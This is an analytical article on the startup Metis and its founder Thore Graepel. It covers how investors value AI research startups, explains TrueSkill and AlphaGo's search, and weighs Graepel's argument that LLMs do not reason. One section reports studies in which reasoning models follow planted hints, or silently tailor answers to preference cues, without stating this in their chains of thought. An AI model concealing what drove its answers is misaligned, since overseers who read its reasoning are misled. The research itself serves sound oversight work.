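Investors in another LLM company have to expect it to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which can spend far more on chips. A startup with a different approach may face fewer rivals. Dina makes this point about world models, and Graepel told Butcher that the large laboratories' focus on scaling had left other research neglected.

Sonya Huang, a Sequoia partner, said that fewer than a handful of people had done "truly foundational work" and that Silver was one of them. Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed, the round's other lead investor, saw Silver's whole career as an argument for building intelligence without relying on human knowledge. On this view, investors are paying for a researcher's judgment about what to try next, and a famous researcher can also recruit other good researchers.

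Poetiq's backers had a more cautious argument. Its software works with any leading LLM, so Poetiq benefits when OpenAI or Google releases a better model. Philipp Stauffer of FYRFLY Venture Partners, which co-led the round, praised the company for not competing with those models. Metis might be able to make the same argument if it uses other companies' LLMs as components, but Graepel has told Butcher that systems like his could eventually replace all existing AI.

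The British government's Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank both invested in Ineffable. In *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said this was partly to help AI companies grow in Britain. Metis is also in London, though no report suggests it has asked the fund for money.

A small chance of success can be acceptable to an investor if the price is low enough. In the earlier example, a firm pays $40 million for 20% of Metis and still owns 12.8% after two more funding rounds. If the firm sees a 5% chance of success and expects to lose everything otherwise, it needs a successful Metis to be worth about $6.3 billion to break even on average.

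Ineffable's first investors, diluted in the same way, would keep about 14%. If Ineffable also had a 5% chance of success, they would need it to be worth about $160 billion. Its odds may well be better, but to justify the same target value as Metis they would have to be around 25 times better, which is impossible because that would be a 125% chance. Ineffable's investors must therefore believe either that Metis has much less than a 5% chance or, more plausibly, that Ineffable could become enormous.

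### Why they might lose their money

Large laboratories can copy an idea once someone has shown it works. DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's o1 by only a few months. Discovery Loop already has this problem because, as The Decoder noted, OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to automate research. Both have more computing power than any startup in the table, and customers waiting.

Metis looks especially exposed to competition. In the same discussion on X, Graepel said that people reason better with pen and paper, and better still when they follow the scientific method. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that an LLM with similar tools would count as reasoning too, and wondered whether this was what Graepel planned to build. If Duvenaud is right, OpenAI could add a record of evidence and a checking program to its own model. Metis would then need another advantage,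 such as a large store of verified knowledge or access to customers' private data.

A founder's fame is also weak evidence about a product. The 2016 AlphaGo paper had 20 authors, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the result depended on any one of them. Success at Go may not carry over to problems without fixed rules. Exame observes that funds often invest in these teams before a product exists, when they have little to judge besides the founders' reputation.

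Discovery Loop shows that a buyer may have little evidence to judge a company by, even at a later stage. The company says that each of its 43 staff is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations Dean knows, but Infobae notes that it gave no data to support this. It has run more than 5,000 automated improvement cycles, but that figure doesn't measure how much anything improved.

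Poetiq had stronger evidence when it announced its funding round. Its founders also say that LLMs are poor tools for deep reasoning, and they had tested their alternative on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve but that were then difficult for AI systems. Poetiq's system, running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, beat the previous leader, Google's own Gemini 3 Deep Think, at half the cost per task. The result didn't show that Poetiq could build a business, but investors could check it. Metis, which is seeking a similar sum, has published nothing comparable.

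### What became of earlier companies

There seems to be no systematic data on how such research startups turn out, and individual cases vary. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind and co-founded the French company Mistral, which raised €105 million in its first round in 2023. By September 2025, investors valued it at €11.7 billion. Reflection AI, whose co-founder Ioannis Antonoglou also worked on AlphaGo, raised $2 billion in October 2025, about a year and a half after it began.

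The French startup H Company, which had four former DeepMind researchers among its five founders, announced a $220 million first funding round in May 2024. Three of those researchers had left by the end of August, citing disagreements over how to run the business.

Shazeer's career shows that investors can do well even if a startup doesn't become a lasting rival to the large laboratories. He left Google to found Character.AI, whose investors made money when Google paid billions of dollars in 2024 to hire him and some of his team back. Less than two years later, he left Google again for OpenAI.

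Rising valuations are easier to find than completed successes. Thinking Machines Lab, co-founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported funding talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion, excluding the new investment. Early investors can't turn that gain into cash until they sell their shares. All five of these companies build LLMs or products based on them, so even their successes are poor evidence that an alternative to LLMs will pay off.

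## Graepel's earlier work, from TrueSkill to AlphaGo

Graepel's two best-known projects are much better documented than Metis. At Microsoft he helped develop TrueSkill, which rates players of online games and records how uncertain each rating is. He later worked on AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves.

### TrueSkill

Online games are more fun when the players are well matched, so a gaming service needs an estimate of each player's skill. Chess already had a method, which Arpad Elo developed in 1959. It gives each player a single rating, and a wider gap between two ratings means the higher-rated player is more likely to win. After each game the loser gives up points to the winner, and a surprising result moves more points than an expected one. But the rating doesn't show how many games it is based on. Two lucky wins can produce the same number as hundreds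 of games, so chess organisations treat a rating as provisional for the first 20 games or so.

*TrueSkill*, a 2006 paper by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, proposed storing two numbers for each player. The mean, μ, is the best estimate of the player's skill. The uncertainty, σ, is the standard deviation of a bell curve around that estimate, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the true skill lies within one σ of μ. On Xbox Live, Microsoft's gaming service, every new player started with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33.

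TrueSkill is Bayesian, meaning it combines an earlier belief with new evidence according to the rules of probability. It assumes that people play somewhat above or below their skill in any one game, and that the better performance wins. The size of this variation, β, was 4.17 on Xbox Live, half the initial uncertainty about a newcomer's skill.

Suppose that player 1 beats player 2 in a game without draws. TrueSkill first calculates the total uncertainty about the difference between their performances, *c*, and the winner's expected lead measured in units of *c*:

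*c*² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²

*t* = (μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ *c*

It then calculates two correction factors:

*V* = N(*t*) ÷ Φ(*t*)

*W* = *V* × (*V* + *t*)

N(*t*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *t*. Φ(*t*) is the area under the curve to the left of *t*, which is also the probability that player 1 would win. *V* is large when the result is a surprise. The new values are:

new μ₁ = μ₁ + *V* × σ₁² ÷ *c*

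new μ₂ = μ₂ − *V* × σ₂² ÷ *c*

new σ₁² = σ₁² × (1 − *W* × σ₁² ÷ *c*²), and the same for σ₂

For two newcomers, *c*² is 173.6 and *c* is about 13.2. Neither player is the favourite, so *t* is 0, *V* is 0.798 and *W* is 0.637. The winner's mean rises by 4.2 to about 29.2, and the loser's falls to about 20.8. Both uncertainties fall from 8.33 to about 7.2, because the result gives a little information about each player's skill.

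If the same two people play again, TrueSkill gives the first winner a 76% chance of winning. A second win would move each player's mean by only 1.8, but a win for the other player would move each mean by 5.7.

The size of the change also depends on how uncertain each player's rating is. Suppose a newcomer beats an established player whose mean is also 25 but whose uncertainty is only 2. The newcomer gains 5.3 points and the established player loses 0.3. Elo's method would move both ratings by the same amount.

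Xbox Live displayed a cautious rating, μ − 3σ. A newcomer therefore started at 0 and had about 7.6 after beating another newcomer. To reach the top of the leaderboard, a player had to win often enough for the uncertainty, σ, to shrink.

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of games from the test version of the shooting game Halo 2. TrueSkill predicted the order of finish slightly better in three of the four types of game. In one-on-one games, it was wrong 32.4% of the time and Elo 33.2%. The difference was larger when they tested each system on the 20% of games that the other had rated closest. In one-on-one games, TrueSkill was then wrong 30.8% of the time and Elo 40.6%.

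TrueSkill did slightly worse than Elo at predicting games between small teams, possibly because it treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances. Most of these games were capture-the-flag, where that assumption may not hold.

The system also had to choose who played whom. Herbrich and colleagues noted that the best match for the players is also the most informative one for the rating system, because its result is the hardest to predict. If a champion beats a beginner, the result gives the system almost no new information about either player's skill.

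TrueSkill was already rating hundreds of thousands of games a day on Xbox when the paper appeared, so Graepel has contributed to a system that worked at large scale outside a laboratory. The paper doesn't show how the three researchers divided the work. Graepel says in *TrueSkill Skill Rating System* that the method is now in textbooks, and that he and his colleagues later extended it to track how players' skills change over time. TrueSkill also had very good evidence, since every game ended in a result that the console recorded automatically.

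### Predicting expert moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones stay in place unless the opponent captures them by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

Graepel was working on Go long before he joined DeepMind. In 2006 he, David Stern and Ralf Herbrich published a method for predicting experts' moves from the pattern of stones around each possible move. It resembled TrueSkill in that it treated an expert's choice of move as a win for that move's pattern over the patterns of all the other legal moves. After training on 181,000 expert games, the program ranked the expert's move first in 34% of test positions. The three researchers suggested that a Go program could use such predictions to decide which moves to search, which is roughly what AlphaGo did nine years later.

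### How AlphaGo's networks learned

A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical Go position, and a game lasts about 150 moves. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to check. A chess program can roughly estimate who is winning by counting the pieces, but this doesn't work in Go because every stone has the same value, as the Czech technology site SMARTmania points out.

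In a DeepMind podcast for AlphaGo's tenth anniversary, Graepel called Go a "perfect challenge" because its simple rules lead to such complex play, according to ITPro's *A definitive preview of the AI era*.

From 2006, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search. They played many fast, partly random games from the current position and concentrated on the moves that won most often. This took them to the level of strong amateurs. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) kept the search and added two neural networks to guide it.

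The policy network takes a board position and assigns each legal move a probability. The team trained it to predict the human player's move in about 28 million positions from games between strong players on an online Go server. It ranked the human move first 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system from another group.

The team then made a copy of this network and improved it through reinforcement learning. The copy played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and every move it made in a game received a reward of +1 if it won or −1 if it lost. This reward is crude, because a won game can contain bad moves, but the errors tend to cancel out over many games. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, without looking ahead, while Pachi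 ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The value network estimates who will win from a given position. In the first attempt to train it, the network memorised the games, because successive positions in a game differ by only a stone or two and all have the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on but 0.37 on new ones. The team solved this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking just one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

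The value network evaluated positions almost as accurately as playing each one out to the end many times with the self-play network, and it used 15,000 times less computation.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo's tree search starts from the current position and repeats four steps, often many thousands of times:

1. Selection. From the current position, AlphaGo follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, until it reaches the edge of the part of the tree it has already built.
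2. Expansion. If it has reached a position often enough, it adds that position to the tree and uses the policy network to assign a probability to each legal move from there.
3. Evaluation. The value network estimates the result, and a much faster and weaker policy also plays the game out to the end, which is called a rollout. AlphaGo averages the two.
4. Backup. AlphaGo adds one visit to every move on the path and updates each move's average value.

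The fast policy recognises small patterns of stones. One type of pattern, a diamond of 12 points around the previous move, comes from the 2006 paper by Stern, Herbrich and Graepel. The fast policy chooses a move in two millionths of a second, while the policy network takes three thousandths.

In the selection step, AlphaGo picks the move with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *k* × *P* × √*T* ÷ (1 + *N*)

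*Q* is the average value of the move so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of visits to the move, and *T* is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant *k* controls how much the program explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus for plausible moves that the search has not examined much.

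Suppose that *k* is 1 and that AlphaGo has made 100 visits from a position. Two moves account for nearly all of them.

| Move | Probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.60 × 10 ÷ 91 = 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.05 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.05 × 10 ÷ 10 = 0.05 | 0.63 |

AlphaGo searches B next, although the policy network assigns A 12 times the probability. If the average values stayed the same, AlphaGo would visit B about 77 times in a row before returning to A. In practice, further search might reveal a strong reply to B, which would lower B's value.

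With *k* set to 5, as in the real program, the two moves score almost the same, about 0.83. A higher *k* gives more weight to the policy network's output and less to the results of the search so far.

When its time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Choosing by average value would be riskier, since a move with only a few visits can have a high average by luck.

The search uses the original policy network, which imitates human players, even though the self-play version is the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that this worked better, presumably because people consider a variety of good moves, while the self-play network concentrates on a single move. They also found that the value network worked better when it learned from the games of the stronger self-play version.

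### Graepel's part in AlphaGo

Constantin's headline calls Graepel an "AlphaGo co-creator", which is fair if readers understand that there were many co-creators. The project began in 2013 with David Silver and Aja Huang, and Chris Maddison joined them in 2014, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). Graepel joined DeepMind in 2015, and the team submitted its paper that November, so he had worked on AlphaGo there for less than a year by then.

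The paper lists each author's contributions. Graepel was one of eight people who designed and implemented the search, one of six who managed or advised on the project, and one of four who wrote the paper. He is not listed among the 12 who designed and trained the neural networks. Silver and Huang share credit as the main contributors.

His listed role in AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, is smaller. He is listed as one of nine managers and advisers and one of three writers, but not as a designer of its learning algorithm or search.

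Graepel does not seem to claim more than this. DeepMind's anniversary podcast introduced him as a member of the "AlphaGo team", according to Audible's *10 Years of AlphaGo*. His technical work was on AlphaGo's search, the part most relevant to what he now says about reasoning.

### Move 37 and Move 78

In its second game against Lee Sedol, in Seoul in March 2016, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, in a part of the board with few stones. One commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game.

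DeepMind's engineers then checked the policy network, which had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose the move. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, explains that the figure comes from the network trained to imitate people. It is therefore a model's estimate based on games between strong online players, not a count of how often professionals play such moves. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者* (2026) reported that the move later became part of an argument about what language models lack.

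If the policy network tells the search where to look, how does a move with a probability of 0.0001 get searched at all?

The formula makes this possible because the bonus for an unvisited move grows with the total number of visits, while the bonuses for popular moves shrink as AlphaGo visits them. If all the moves had the same average value, AlphaGo would divide its visits roughly in proportion to their probabilities, and a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would get its first visit after about 10,000 simulations.

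The unlikely move gets its first visit later if another move already looks good. Suppose that other move has a probability of 0.60 and a value of 0.20, and that unvisited moves start with a value of 0. With the constant at 5, the unlikely move is first visited after about 170,000 simulations.

AlphaGo was fast enough to do this. Silver and colleagues reported about 1,000 rollouts a second for each processor thread, and the single-machine version used 40 search threads, so at best it could run 170,000 simulations in four or five seconds. The version that played in Seoul ran on many machines, and each player had two hours. These numbers are only a rough guide to that match, because the Seoul version also used larger networks and the search rescales the policy network's probabilities before using them.

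After the first visit, the move's average value, which comes from rollouts and from a value network trained through self-play, matters more and more. If both rated the position after Move 37 highly, the search would have kept returning to the move, however rarely a human would have played it.

Two games later, the same mechanism probably caused AlphaGo to lose. In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. Google DeepMind gives this move the same 1 in 10,000 probability as Move 37. AlphaGo blundered in reply. Demis Hassabis wrote that day that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was around 70% at move 79 and did not collapse until move 87.

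AlphaGo is less likely to find a surprising reply from its opponent than a surprising move of its own. Every simulation starts from the current position, but far fewer reach any given position several moves ahead. If AlphaGo reaches such a position only 2,000 times, it will probably never try a reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000. SMARTmania describes this as a weakness of the policy network, which avoids most of the search by ruling out moves it rates as extremely unlikely.

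### How much the search contributes

DeepMind measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing it and playing tournaments. The ratings below come from the 2016 paper and use the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. Each version ran on one machine with five seconds per move.

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
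| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| With a simple pattern-based policy in place of the policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |

Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs in the tournament, had a rating of 1,929. So the policy network by itself was weaker than a good conventional program, and AlphaGo became much stronger than its rivals only when it combined the networks with search.

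*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in 2017, described AlphaGo Zero, which started with random play and trained without any human games. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win, and the program used no rollouts.

AlphaGo Zero ran a search of 1,600 simulations for each position in its practice games. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to each move's share of visits in the search, and its predicted result closer to the game's actual result. A better network improved the next search, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

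This gives the network something useful to learn from at every move. In *Eric Jang*, a summary of an interview with Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo, the podcaster Dwarkesh contrasts this with simple reinforcement learning for language models, where training has to work out which of perhaps 100,000 tokens led to the right answer.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The team then trained a larger version for 40 days and tested it with and without search, again allowing five seconds per move.

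| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| The version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| The version that beat Fan Hui, the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to the network's rating. If the Elo scale holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. *Truth from Zero (2017)*, a post on Richard Lipton's computer science blog, puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, which would place the network alone roughly 600 points below them.

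The comparison is good evidence that looking ahead made a large difference in Go. But the network alone was almost as strong as the complete system that beat Fan Hui, which used 176 graphics chips to search. A network can therefore learn to produce, in a single step, moves that an earlier program needed a long search to find. People who think language models can learn to reason could cite this as evidence.

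The network learned from millions of searches, so turning the search off during play, as the test did, removes only part of the search's contribution. The result also doesn't show how much search would help elsewhere, because the quality of a search depends on how accurately it predicts what each move leads to.

### What Go supplies

Silver and colleagues listed all the knowledge of Go that was built into AlphaGo Zero and would have to be replaced for another game. The list is short, but few real-world problems come with comparable information.

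The first item is perfect knowledge of the rules. AlphaGo can calculate exactly what the board will look like after any sequence of moves, so it makes no mistakes about the positions even 30 moves ahead. A program that plans chemical reactions has to predict what each step will produce. If each prediction is 95% reliable and the errors are independent, every prediction in a 30-step plan will be right only 21% of the time.

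The state of the game is also fully visible to both players, so AlphaGo's search does not need to represent uncertainty about where the stones are. A doctor, however, sees symptoms and test results but not the disease itself, and has to keep several possibilities in mind. TrueSkill deals with a problem of this kind, because it can only infer a player's hidden skill from results.

Because the rules also determine who has won, the value network could learn from 30 million correctly labelled positions without human labelling. AlphaGo Zero's designers still had to choose their scoring rules carefully, because the usual human rules can be unclear if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory. They trained the program under stricter rules that a computer can apply to any final position. In medicine or law, experts may disagree about the right answer, and it can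 take years to learn who was right.

Go also allows fast practice in which mistakes do no harm. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A laboratory that needs a day for each experiment would take more than 13,000 years to run that many one after another.

Some of these requirements were less strict than they looked. Dean notes that MuZero, a successor from 2020, learned to play Atari video games without being given the rules. It built its own model of what its actions would lead to, though it still had a reliable score to learn from. DeepMind also applied related methods to chip layouts, sorting routines, matrix multiplication and mathematical proofs, and Dean puts the improvements at 5–30% across these problems. In each case, as in Go, a program could check or score the result automatically, so the successes extend AlphaGo's approach mainly to problems with this property.

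A program can evaluate positions incorrectly in the middle of a game even when the rules are reliable and the final winner is certain. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a very strong Go program trained similarly to AlphaGo Zero. According to SMARTmania, another computer program had found that KataGo failed to detect the danger when an opponent slowly encircled one of its groups with a large loop of stones, and Pelrine learned to do this himself. KataGo could search ahead from any of those positions, but the network guiding its search evaluated them incorrectly.

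## Graepel's case that language models do not reason

Graepel's article on reasoning appeared in *MIT Technology Review* about two weeks before Metis launched. Sina Tech's long Chinese summary gives a title that translates roughly as "Don't be fooled: LLMs can't reason". A short Japanese summary, ASCII.jp's *減量薬に「若返り」効果か／LLMは推論していない？* (2026), gives the same main argument.

Graepel starts from Move 37. Search found the move even though the policy network had rated it as very unlikely, so he disagrees with the common description of it as a flash of machine intuition.

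He borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms System 1, for fast, effortless thinking, and System 2, for slow, deliberate thinking. In AlphaGo, the neural networks served as System 1 and the search as System 2. Graepel thinks neither would have been enough alone. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules people had written, which would not have worked for Go.

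In his view, an LLM is a very good System 1 with no System 2. He accepts that chains of thought brought real improvements, but they are still next-token prediction, and no separate mechanism tests the steps. He makes three charges:

1. An LLM has no explicit epistemic state. It keeps no record of which hypotheses it is considering, how confident it is in each, what the evidence is and what remains open, so nobody can inspect such a record or correct it.
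2. An LLM does not separate what it knows from how it uses that knowledge. Both are in the weights.
3. LLMs often invent their explanations afterwards. A model may reach an answer by one route and describe another.

If an LLM recommends a treatment that harms a patient, Graepel wants investigators to be able to tell whether the LLM reasoned badly, accepted poor evidence or started from a false assumption. He concludes that a bigger System 1 will never make this possible.

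An LLM by itself lacks the record he describes, but a programmer can partly supply one by writing software that makes the model keep a file of hypotheses, with a confidence for each, and update it after every step. Whether the file determines the model's answer is a harder question.

Graepel called the mixing of knowledge and reasoning the "original sin" of the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs. The mixing matters most when knowledge changes. If a regulator halves the maximum dose of a drug, a hospital can correct its database with one edit, but it can't find and change the old dose in an LLM's weights. It can give the LLM the new guideline, as many products do, but the LLM may still give the old dose. Graepel told Butcher that people could inspect, edit and control access to explicitly stored knowledge.

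AlphaGo falls short of the same standard. Its engineers could see in the search tree how often the program had visited Move 37 and the move's average value, but they couldn't tell why the value network rated the resulting positions highly, because that knowledge was in the network's weights.

### Does the chain of thought report the real reasons?

The charge of invented explanations is the easiest to test. Researchers can't simply look inside a network and read off the true cause of an answer, so they plant a cause themselves. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023, and the usual version now has four steps:

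1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that favours a particular wrong answer. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

If the model first chose B, then switched to C, and its chain of thought discusses the chemistry for a page without mentioning the professor, the researchers count that chain of thought as unfaithful. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

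In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two reasoning models six kinds of hint and measured how often the models acknowledged in their chains of thought the hints they had used. The rate was 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than faithful ones. Young (2026) reports these figures in *Lie to Me* and repeated the experiment in March 2026 on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions.

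Young found higher rates, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average was 69.7%, but rates varied a lot with the kind of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag attached to the question contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
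| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Appeals to an expert or to consistency went unmentioned more often than hints about cheating. This is a concern in medicine, where a case normally includes a senior colleague's opinion.

The difference between 2025 and 2026 isn't good evidence of progress, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young thinks the rise may be due to the more explicit wording of his hints, a more generous judge, and possibly an update to the model. The judge, an LLM, makes a large difference. When Young applied a second method of judging to the same answers, the average rose to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 68.3% to 98.9%.

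The lowest rate in the table may also be too low. Adding any text to a question can change a model's answer, and some of these changes will be to the hinted option by chance. If that happened in 2% of the 5,976 runs with each kind of hint, there would be about 120 chance switches per kind. They would make up 18% of the 650 cases in the first row but 4% of the 3,232 in the last.

Still, by Young's main measure, about 30% of the switched answers came with no acknowledgement of the hint. These 3,115 answers were roughly one in ten of all the runs with these hints. Users who read only the final answer would see fewer acknowledgements. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

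Agents, which are LLMs that use tools to carry out tasks, also pick up hints from emails and files. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions without a right answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each test included a cue to the user's preferences, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. Some cues stated the preference, and others left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails.

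Gema and colleagues counted only statements in the chain of thought that the model was going to tailor its answer, not passing mentions of the preference. Such statements appeared less often in every model's reasoning when the cue came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points.

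Their measure of silent tailoring is simple:

silent tailoring = share of answers that match the cue × (1 − share of those whose chain of thought states the decision)

If half the answers match the cue and the chain of thought states the decision in 60% of those, 20% of all answers are tailored to the cue without the chain of thought saying so. In the experiment, 43–58% of answers matched. Each topic had only two predefined sides, so some matches may have been coincidences, with no decision to report. The comparison between messages and tools is more reliable because the cue was worded identically in both.

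A model can also do useful computation without writing anything meaningful. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested models with meaningless "filler" tokens placed before their answers. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation, so part of the reasoning can happen without appearing in the text.

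There is also evidence in favour of the chain of thought, which tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, according to a review of earlier research in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). Someone multiplying two eight-digit numbers usually has to write down the partial results, and the same can be true of an LLM. When the model doesn't need the steps, it may settle on an answer early and keep writing. Experiments with hints probably make LLMs look worse than they are on hard problems, because a hint supplies an answer that requires no working.

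A chain of thought can also leave something out without being false. Suppose the professor's opinion makes a model reconsider option C and find a good argument for it. A chain of thought that gives the argument without mentioning the professor is incomplete, but it still contains steps that led to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends a similar view, though its experiments used small models that were already old.

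On this evidence, Graepel is right that a chain of thought can't serve as a complete record of how an LLM reached its answer. "Often" fairly describes the omissions in these tests, but it is less clear whether models often invent whole explanations in ordinary use.

### Can language models reason?

In November 2026, a month after Graepel's article, AI produced its most famous mathematical result so far, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers had been open since 1859.

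On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. When a globe spins, for example, every point on its axis stays on the axis. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. An internal Anthropic model found an operator without one. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

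Earlier in the year, Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, also used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem 1196, a 60-year-old question about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The model supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians verified it, according to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026).

A model can't copy the solution to an open problem from its training data. It may combine known techniques, but so do most mathematicians. If reasoning means producing a new, correct argument with many steps, these systems do it at a level that very few people reach.

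Critics point to failures on much easier tasks. Marcus's *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* cites a review by researchers at Caltech and Stanford that catalogues many kinds of reasoning failure. Nautilus also interviewed Hector Zenil of King's College London, whose team tested LLMs on abstraction and on predicting short sequences, and found that some newer models did worse than older ones. Such failures are hard to predict, which matters to anyone who has to rely on an LLM. But a bad result on one task doesn't invalidate a correct proof. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* called the science "far from settled".

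Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, praised Graepel's article. He wrote that real reasoning must involve search and that LLMs can't do it. He had already said, before leaving Meta in 2025, that scaling LLMs would not be enough to reach human-level AI, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Like Graepel, he has since started a company with a different approach, so he isn't a neutral judge. The same article notes that scaling is still working and that there is little hard evidence it will stop.

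LeCun's requirement is reasonable, but many current systems meet it at least partly. In a chain of thought, a model can try one approach, run into a contradiction and go back to an earlier step. Software around the model can do this more thoroughly by generating a thousand attempts, testing each and keeping those that pass. A coding agent searches whenever it runs a program, reads the error message and tries something else. LeCun could reply that the software does the searching and the LLM only makes suggestions, but the same is true of AlphaGo, which Graepel credits as a whole with reasoning.

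### The exchange with Duvenaud

After the article appeared, David Duvenaud objected on X that all three charges also apply to people, and asked whether he would count as reasoning. Nobody can inspect a person's brain and find a list of beliefs with a confidence beside each one. Knowledge and reasoning are not neatly separated in the brain.

People also make up explanations. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. The hint experiments test LLMs in much the same way, and Young included a version in which the hinted answer always came first in the list.

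Graepel was responding to this objection when he brought up pen and paper and the scientific method. He added that people have to structure their thinking to escape their biases. Duvenaud replied that LLMs with similar tools would then be reasoning by Graepel's definition.

Other users discussed the same point. KingBroken wrote that pen and paper add working memory but don't create an ability to reason. He added that writing also leaves evidence of a person's thinking that others can inspect. Daniel Grant asked whether Graepel wanted to build a model that reasons better internally than either people or LLMs. Graepel had not answered these questions when Sina Tech published its account.

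Graepel did respond to a user who thought the discussion was pointless because LLMs already do so much so well. He asked whether LLMs were reliable where nobody can verify the answer, whether they had produced powerful new scientific theories, and whether the user would let one decide his medical treatment. The user conceded that LLMs were not yet that capable, but blamed current reinforcement learning methods rather than the models' design.

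Duvenaud's argument about the word "reason" is stronger than Graepel's. Once Graepel accepts that people need external tools, he can't fairly test an LLM without them. His main claim then weakens to something like "an LLM does not reason reliably by itself", which few researchers would dispute.

But the comparison with people is a much weaker answer to the complaint about auditing. Hospitals rely on written records and second opinions, not on doctors knowing exactly how their own minds work, and a doctor who makes a serious mistake can be questioned and lose the right to practise. An LLM that is no more transparent than a person would still need similar checks.

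### Can anyone audit the answers?

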